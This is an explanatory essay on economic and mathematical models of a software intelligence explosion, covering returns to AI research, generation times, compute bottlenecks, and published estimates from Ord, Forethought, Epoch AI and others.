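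The philosophical argument doesn't specify how large the first gain would be, how quickly later gains would shrink, or how long each generation would take. Small differences in these values can greatly change the outcome. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 95% as large as the one before, the total improvement is sevenfold. At 98%, it is 130-fold, and we can't determine which rate is right by philosophical argument. If every gain stayed at 10%, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 generations, or about 25 years at six months each but less than two years at two weeks each.

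## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

Economists already have an equation for research in which every discovery makes the next one harder. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for technology in general, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it:

dA/dt = k × L^a × A^(1−b).

Here A is software efficiency, the number of equally capable AI systems that a given stock of chips can run, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. L is the amount of research labor, and k is a constant. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is a penalty for working in parallel, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b, above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

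Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, or the pace of progress:

pace = k × L^a × A^(−b).

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency, A, divides the pace by 2^b. If b is 0.9, each doubling cuts the pace by almost half, so a laboratory can keep the pace steady only by hiring more researchers.

This also shows how the returns to research, r, depend on a and b. Suppose the workforce grows steadily and the pace stays constant. When L doubles, L^a rises by a factor of 2^a, so A^b must rise by the same factor to keep the pace constant. A therefore rises by a factor of 2^(a/b), so it doubles a/b times. Under steady growth, cumulative research effort doubles in the same time as the workforce, so r = a/b.

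### What full automation changes

Once AI systems do all the research, the supply of labor depends on the software. If C is the fixed amount of compute available for running AI researchers, then L = C × A, and the pace becomes

pace = k × C^a × A^(a−b).

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the research workforce without any new chips. The larger workforce multiplies the pace by 2^a, while harder ideas divide it by 2^b. Progress accelerates if a is greater than b, meaning r is above 1, and slows if r is below 1.

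In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + a − b, in the equation for dA/dt. Both versions of r pass 1 where a = b, but their values differ elsewhere. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, a/b is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.3.

Forethought illustrates the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies of it, and four after the next doubling. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one, so progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

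Feedback alone is therefore not enough for an explosion. Chan and colleagues note that better computer chips already power the tools that engineers use to design chips. In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people call any feedback of this kind in AI "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A laboratory could announce recursive self-improvement in the weaker sense whether or not r is above 1.

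### Two trajectories

Suppose efficiency is growing threefold a year at the moment of full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same figure for recent progress. It corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 1.1 a year, since the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.0986. Solving the equation with t in years gives

- a = 0.9, b = 0.6 (r = 1.5): pace = 1.1 ÷ (1 − 0.33t)
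- a = 0.6, b = 0.9 (r = 0.67): pace = 1.1 ÷ (1 + 0.33t)

In the table, the pace is a multiple of the starting pace, and efficiency starts at 1.

| Years | Pace if r = 1.5 | Efficiency if r = 1.5 | Pace if r = 0.67 | Efficiency if r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 36 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| 2.73 | 10 | 2,150 | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 89 | 3 million | 0.50 | 9.9 |

A steady threefold gain each year would give an efficiency of 27 after three years. When r is 1.5, the first two years look fairly ordinary and most of the change comes in the last few months. Efficiency becomes infinite shortly after the three-year mark, when the formula divides by zero. When r is 0.67, the pace halves in about three years and keeps falling, but efficiency never stops rising.

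How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between a and b as well as their ratio, r, because the pace depends on A^(a−b). If a were 0.3 and b were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but the pace would take about eight years to rise tenfold instead of 2.7. Estimates of r from past research can therefore indicate whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon anyone would notice.

### The jump at the moment of automation

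These trajectories start at the old pace, but full automation could suddenly increase research labor. If a company can run far more AI researchers than it had human ones, the pace jumps before any feedback occurs. In the model, if the pace jumps by some factor, the time all later progress takes shrinks by the same factor.

With an eightfold jump, the median in Forethought's simulations, and an r of 1.5, the pace passes ten times its pre-automation level within a month. It reaches 80 times that level after about four months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after four and a half months.

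The jump matters even more when r is below 1. With r at 0.67, the pace starts to fall immediately but takes about 2.7 years to return to its level before automation. By then efficiency has risen about a thousandfold. The first year brings a 74-fold gain, which would have taken almost four years at the old pace, and the first two years' worth of progress at that pace arrives in just over four months. This counts as an intelligence explosion even though progress slows throughout. An explosion can therefore happen when r is below 1, but it feeds itself only if r is above 1.

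A real jump would probably be less abrupt. Before full automation arrives, AI systems that can do most of the research will already have sped it up and made some of the easiest improvements.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When r is above 1, the equation predicts that efficiency will become infinite on a specific date, called a singularity. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to literally become infinite. The model must stop being accurate before that date, but it could still describe much of the rise correctly.

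Ord asks whether growth that is faster than exponential must always lead to a singularity. In the standard model it does, because every equation of the form dA/dt = k × A^s produces one if s is above 1. But economists chose that form partly for convenience. Ord considers the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. A small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

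time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. If it is infinite, there is none, however fast the growth becomes.

When f(A) = A × log A, growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate, log A, keeps rising. But A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the integral of 1 ÷ (A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit. If A starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three.

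An equation like this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil favored the same equation for this reason. But it describes a narrow range of cases, since a modest penalty for parallel work, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would make growth slower than exponential. Ord says this possibility would be only an interesting footnote if improvement were really continuous.

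### Why generation time matters

AI systems improve in steps. A laboratory has to develop a better training method, train a new system and put it to work before research can benefit from it. The standard equation leaves out this delay, so even a tiny improvement speeds up research immediately.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. Suppose instead that each round of improvement takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which is extremely fast growth but always finite. Ord proves that if rounds have a fixed length, no rule for the size of the improvements can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date.

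The case with r = 1.5 shows how much this matters long before infinity. Suppose that improvements in efficiency reach the AI researchers only when a new generation replaces the old one, with everything else as before and no initial jump:

| Generation time | Efficiency after three years | Time until the pace is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 3 million | 2.7 years |
| One month | 2,100 | About 3 years |
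| Six months | 70 | 4.5 years |

With six-month generations and the same a and b, most of the apparent explosion in the first three years disappears, but acceleration still occurs later.

Ord then lets the generation time shrink, and finds that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and A eventually exceeds every level. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

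The size of each improvement hardly matters to this result. A singularity requires infinitely many ever-shorter rounds to fit into a finite time. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, they total two years, so adding one unit to A each round would produce a singularity. Even multiplying A by 2^A each round would not produce one if the rounds took 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, because their total length is infinite.

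In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a mathematical model of AI speeding up AI research. Suppose AIs do the research, and they take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But designers who think twice as fast would not get chip factories built twice as fast.

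Doubling time, the measure that most forecasts use, cannot reveal this limit. Suppose every round takes six months, but the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third raises it sixteenfold, and so on. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there will never be a singularity because each round still takes six months. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

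### How likely an endless acceleration is

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already redesign the instructions and tools around itself in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes it a good researcher, and the gains would probably run out quickly unless the underlying model also improved. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

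If each round has a minimum length, growth can be faster than exponential for a while without ever approaching a vertical asymptote. Ord calls this the default outcome once the models include generation time. He finds a sequence of four phases plausible:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. As AI takes over, generation time falls and growth speeds up.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum. If each round still multiplies capability by a similar factor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
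4. Capability levels off near some limit.

The limit could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, or neural networks may be less efficient than some design nobody has found. Progress could also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at very different levels.

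Ord's argument is a strong reason to doubt an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, with capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that years of progress could happen in months. If each generation took at least one month and tripled efficiency, efficiency could still rise more than 500,000-fold in a year without a singularity.

Ord's results weaken a common way of looking for an explosion. Suppose a company found that some measure of AI ability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard model, growth rates that keep rising with the level of technology lead to a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would increase about 310-fold in a year and remain finite at every later date. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole curve,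 including parts that no one has observed yet. An r above 1 over some period is therefore only limited evidence for a continuing explosion.

The choice of measure can also create a singularity when nothing dramatic is happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If its success rate on some kind of task rises to 100%, that time becomes infinite, though the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work.

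### Forethought's simulations

Estimating the size of an explosion requires values for the initial jump, r and the distance to the limits of software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) drew thousands of combinations from ranges of these values and simulated each one. It assumed that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900, and that compute then stays constant.

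| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labor on the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last row corresponds to a in the standard model. It is lower than in the worked cases because research also needs compute for experiments, and that compute does not grow. At the median of 0.3, doubling the workforce raises the pace of research by only 23%.

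Forethought measured the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. It attributed half of that progress to software and half to additional compute, so making three years of overall progress in one year through software alone would require software to advance six times as fast as before. The columns marked "constant" are a simple check in which the pace of software progress jumps by a factor from Forethought's range and then stays there.

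| Overall progress | Within a year, simulated | Within a year, constant | Within four months, simulated | Within four months, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

Forethought concludes that AI progress over a year will probably average more than three times today's pace and could average more than ten times. But the constant columns, which assume no feedback, give nearly the same figures for a full year. Over that period, the simulations that speed up roughly balance those that slow down, so the probabilities depend mainly on the guess about the initial jump. Over four months, though, the feedback loop doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible.

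The evidence for the size of the jump is thin. Five AI researchers estimated how much such an abundance of labor would speed up their field. Their direct answers implied about a tenfold increase in the pace of software progress, and their estimates for separate sources of improvement implied 28-fold. Another calculation, based on researchers' guesses about how much slower they would work with a tenth of the compute, gave 21-fold. An economic formula gave 15-fold. In that formula, having 30 times as many researchers raised the pace by a factor of 2.8, while making them think 30 times as fast raised it by 5.5, because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought chose a lower median of eight to be cautious. Since the five researchers were guessing about a situation no one has experienced, the real figure could easily fall outside the range of 2 to 32.

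The median r of 1.2 doesn't produce much acceleration either. In the simulations, r falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, so in the median case most of the progress happens while the pace is falling from a high level. The steady decline in r is a simplifying assumption. Returns might stay high until software is close to its limit, or collapse long before then.

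Forethought also says that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a radically new approach to AI. This follows almost directly from its assumed limit on progress, which is at most 16 years' worth in any simulation. To estimate the limit, Forethought compares AI with people, supposing that training the first fully automated researcher might take about 10^28 operations, compared with 10^24 for a human brain growing up. Matching human efficiency would therefore allow roughly a 10,000-fold improvement. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for data and learning methods better than the brain's, but calls this part largely guesswork.

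A variant of the simulation accounts for the time needed to train each new system. Developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and the results hardly change. But the variant lets training time halve whenever the pace doubles, with no minimum, so it doesn't test the limit that Ord considers most likely. Another variant replaces the sudden jump with a gradual rise over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then increases from 18% to 32%, probably because that variant also uses a higher r and more distant limits.

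### More labor or greater intelligence

All these models describe growth in the amount of research labor, but their equations don't represent individual AI systems becoming smarter. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". A workforce with a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same ability would not be a superintelligence.

Forethought tries to account for better abilities by converting them into labor. If an improvement speeds up research as much as doubling the number of AI systems would, it counts as one doubling of software. Forethought therefore assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, which is a 16-fold gain per year, compared with the threefold yearly gain in the worked cases above. The conversion makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that more researchers can always make up for less ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence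 Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Ord sees the labor model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on increasing their intelligence whenever that was more productive. This is reasonable if the systems can already do every research task as well as the best people. But if the next important advance needs an insight beyond any existing researcher, additional copies might achieve much less than the model predicts, and it would then overestimate progress.

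To predict superintelligence from faster progress, a forecaster must also assume something about how ability grows with efficiency. Forethought measures progress by effective compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress would be a millionfold increase. It cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that this might allow a thousand times as many AI systems, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. A company might go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts to 30 million that surpass those experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one. That would plausibly count as superintelligence, at least in AI research. But the estimate depends on the relationship between compute and ability continuing far beyond the range where anyone has measured it.

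Progress may also be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than others, which could cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If AI can improve only one of two processes that a system needs, the other eventually becomes the bottleneck. Until then, the spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

AI might also improve explosively at making algorithms more efficient, where results are easy to test, but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop between AI and AI research can accelerate in this way without a matching acceleration in broader abilities or the economy. This would be a software explosion, but it would not yet have produced superintelligence.

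## Estimates from past research: diminishing returns and limited compute

The main evidence for the value of r in the models is the record of how much effort past progress took. The best-known record is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As Chan and colleagues summarize it, researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development made the easier discoveries first, so maintaining the same rate of progress has taken far more researchers.

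Ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1, so diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought, Davidson estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. At an r of 7, adding about 10% to cumulative research doubles the computing power that a dollar buys. Both figures may be somewhat too high, and they count all research spending, including equipment. If only the number of researchers grew, r would be lower.

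### Returns in AI and other software

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. The simplest example in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's report for Forethought covers algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the efficiency of the median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though programming jobs are a crude stand-in for research on algorithms.

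Researchers usually measure AI efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI found that training an image recognition system to a given standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 8 months for language models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a language model of a given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on an estimated doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running models.

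Epoch AI also estimated r for several fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers. The table adds the rough figure for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a standard class of logic problems) | 3.5 |
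| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and its estimate runs from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for factors these figures omit. They thought improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because compute for experiments had been growing throughout the period but would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Each adjustment is a judgment based on little data and is as large as the gap between the chess and reinforcement learning estimates.

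### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) gives newer estimates of r for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the language model interval is entirely above 1.

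In September 2026, Chan and colleagues concluded that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about 1.5 years. The 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

The calculation uses the standard model. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. The pace depends on A^(a−b), so each doubling of efficiency multiplies it by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold pace requires about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine doublings take

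4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The estimate of a, 1.40, is suspiciously high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard model's penalty for duplicated work keeps a at or below 1. With a = 0.6 and the same r, reaching a tenfold pace would take about three years.

The calculation also leaves out a jump in research labor when AI automates research, a jump that would shorten the wait. Chan and colleagues expect it to be large. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues think could be ten times too high or too low. This estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute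 to run than today's systems.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r is uncertain. Existing estimates track the efficiency of training AI, while the number of AI systems doing research depends on the efficiency of running them. Compute and research staff grew together, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from more compute, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published authors in each field, which could bias the result in either direction, depending on where they drew the field's boundary. Economists have tested the equation only against growth of a few percent a year. Eth and Davidson are co-authors of the paper by Chan and colleagues, so it is not an independent check on their earlier argument.

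### Data, stubborn tasks and slow training runs

Diminishing returns are the best measured of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. They describe the evidence on the other three (limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes) as mixed, indirect or missing.

According to Chan and colleagues, new internet data will probably arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. Developers already get around part of this limit with reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check an answer quickly. Nobody knows how widely the method will work in other fields. AI agents can also test changes to AI systems quickly, but biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

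The evidence on research tasks that are hard to automate is theoretical. In the growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can overcome the bottlenecks these tasks create. But Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much they would slow the rest.

Training runs are probably the most important slow process, and can take three months or more. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or use efficiency gains to shorten each run. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach could go.

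### A ceiling on the pace of research

The most contested friction is compute for experiments. AI research relies heavily on trial and error, and the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold while the chips they use to test their ideas stayed the same. Economists often describe two inputs that depend on each other with the constant-elasticity formula. Applied to AI research with equal weights, it is

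pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is compute for experiments and L is research labor, both set to 1 today. The exponent ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are. When ρ is −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83), this limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

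Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Critics at Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six. The table shows what the formula implies for several values of ρ.

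| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with 1 million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Changing ρ from −0.2 to 0 triples the pace with a thousand times the labor, and multiplies it by 42 with a million times the labor. A weak bottleneck would therefore slow an explosion little at first but a great deal later.

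The ceiling depends on the equal weights as much as on the exponent. Tadepalli cites a figure from Ho and Whitfill that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, compute should have a weight of two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

A ceiling of 8 or even 6 would still allow several years of progress in one year, at least briefly. But because ideas get harder to find, the pace would start to fall once research came close to its ceiling.

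### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity for AI companies themselves, using the price of compute relative to wages. If companies use much more compute per employee when its relative price falls, compute and labor are probably good substitutes.

They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

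Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and labor, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. When they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more large experiments.

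The results differ because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute as its price fell, which suggests that they were replacing labor with compute. But the largest models grew faster than computing prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive probably can't easily do without it.

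The elasticity determines how large r must be for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute:

| Elasticity | Condition for continuing acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with compute at two-thirds of spending | r above 3 |
| Below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are all below 3. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI.

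Neither of their estimates is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. The ratio comes from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Assuming a fixed ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments identical for every company and year, so the data contain no variation from which to measure its effect. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

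The estimate of 2.58 rests on better data but is also fragile. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. Adding the size of training runs to the equation also changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if compute alone were the right input.

### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

Davidson argues that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research because they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites guessed that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Over longer periods, industries also reorganize around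 whatever input is abundant, and estimates of the elasticity rise. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could finish reorganizing in days or weeks.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the system. He therefore estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He bases this largely on his own judgment and conversations with researchers, and grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

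His best reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers. Critics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and those models keep growing. Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of compute over the past decade. The number of possible near-frontier experiments has therefore fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

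Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that response. It describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10^15 operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. Most of that advantage comes from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

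Measured efficiency could therefore have risen quickly for years after these inventions just because companies were training larger models. Some of the progress Davidson points to may have come from larger training runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would not make those gains.

Small experiments can also mislead researchers about what works at large scale. A method that helps only large models will look worthless in a small test. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, although the same approach became very important for models around the size of GPT-4. Conversely, a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has described many changes that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute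 to find and test (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, 2025).

Small experiments can still be informative, though. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates their trend by five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain much of recent progress, in which case scale would matter less.

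Correcting the assumed speed of software progress, by contrast, raises r. Many estimates of r assume that software improves threefold a year, but Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. As a continuous growth rate, tenfold a year is about twice as fast as threefold, so this correction alone would roughly double r.

Despite their opposing arguments, the two sides make similar forecasts. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year. Epoch AI's analysis predicts strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size.

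### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

The estimates of r above combine all software progress into one number. In October 2026, Tadepalli divided software progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing a task better with the same compute counts as efficiency. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

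If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do hold everything back. Suppose AI labor is unlimited but people must still do a share h of the tasks. Research output then cannot exceed

output of the human researchers alone × h^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61. If people still do half the tasks, unlimited AI labor raises output at most sixfold. If they do a tenth, the limit is about 370-fold. The human share has to keep shrinking quickly for research to keep accelerating.

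If efficiency lags, AI may be able to do nearly every task, but the company can't run enough AI researchers. The company spreads its fixed compute over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Tadepalli measures each condition as a return on research, which must be above 1:

- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort
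- capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Efficiency grows at a continuous rate of about 0.92 per year, and effort, measured by the number of staff at leading AI companies, grows at about 0.86. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.07.

No public record shows which AI research tasks AI can already do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work people still do. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and counts only that part, because compute would be fixed in a software explosion. The share of work left to people therefore shrinks at a rate of about 1.16 a year,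 which gives capability returns of 3.45.

The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the figure to about 30%. With the other inputs unchanged, this reduces capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold. A larger worry is that METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, while much of AI research has neither.

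Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that reflects the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Both capability and efficiency improved fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the data are too poor to support a precise figure.

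### Why efficiency is the main uncertainty

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five of the other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

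Efficiency matters so much because the central estimate is close to 1 and the sources disagree by more than a factor of ten. The last column below divides each source's growth rate by 0.86:

| What the source measures | Growth rate per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run a language model | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image recognition system | 0.92 | 1.07 |
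| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

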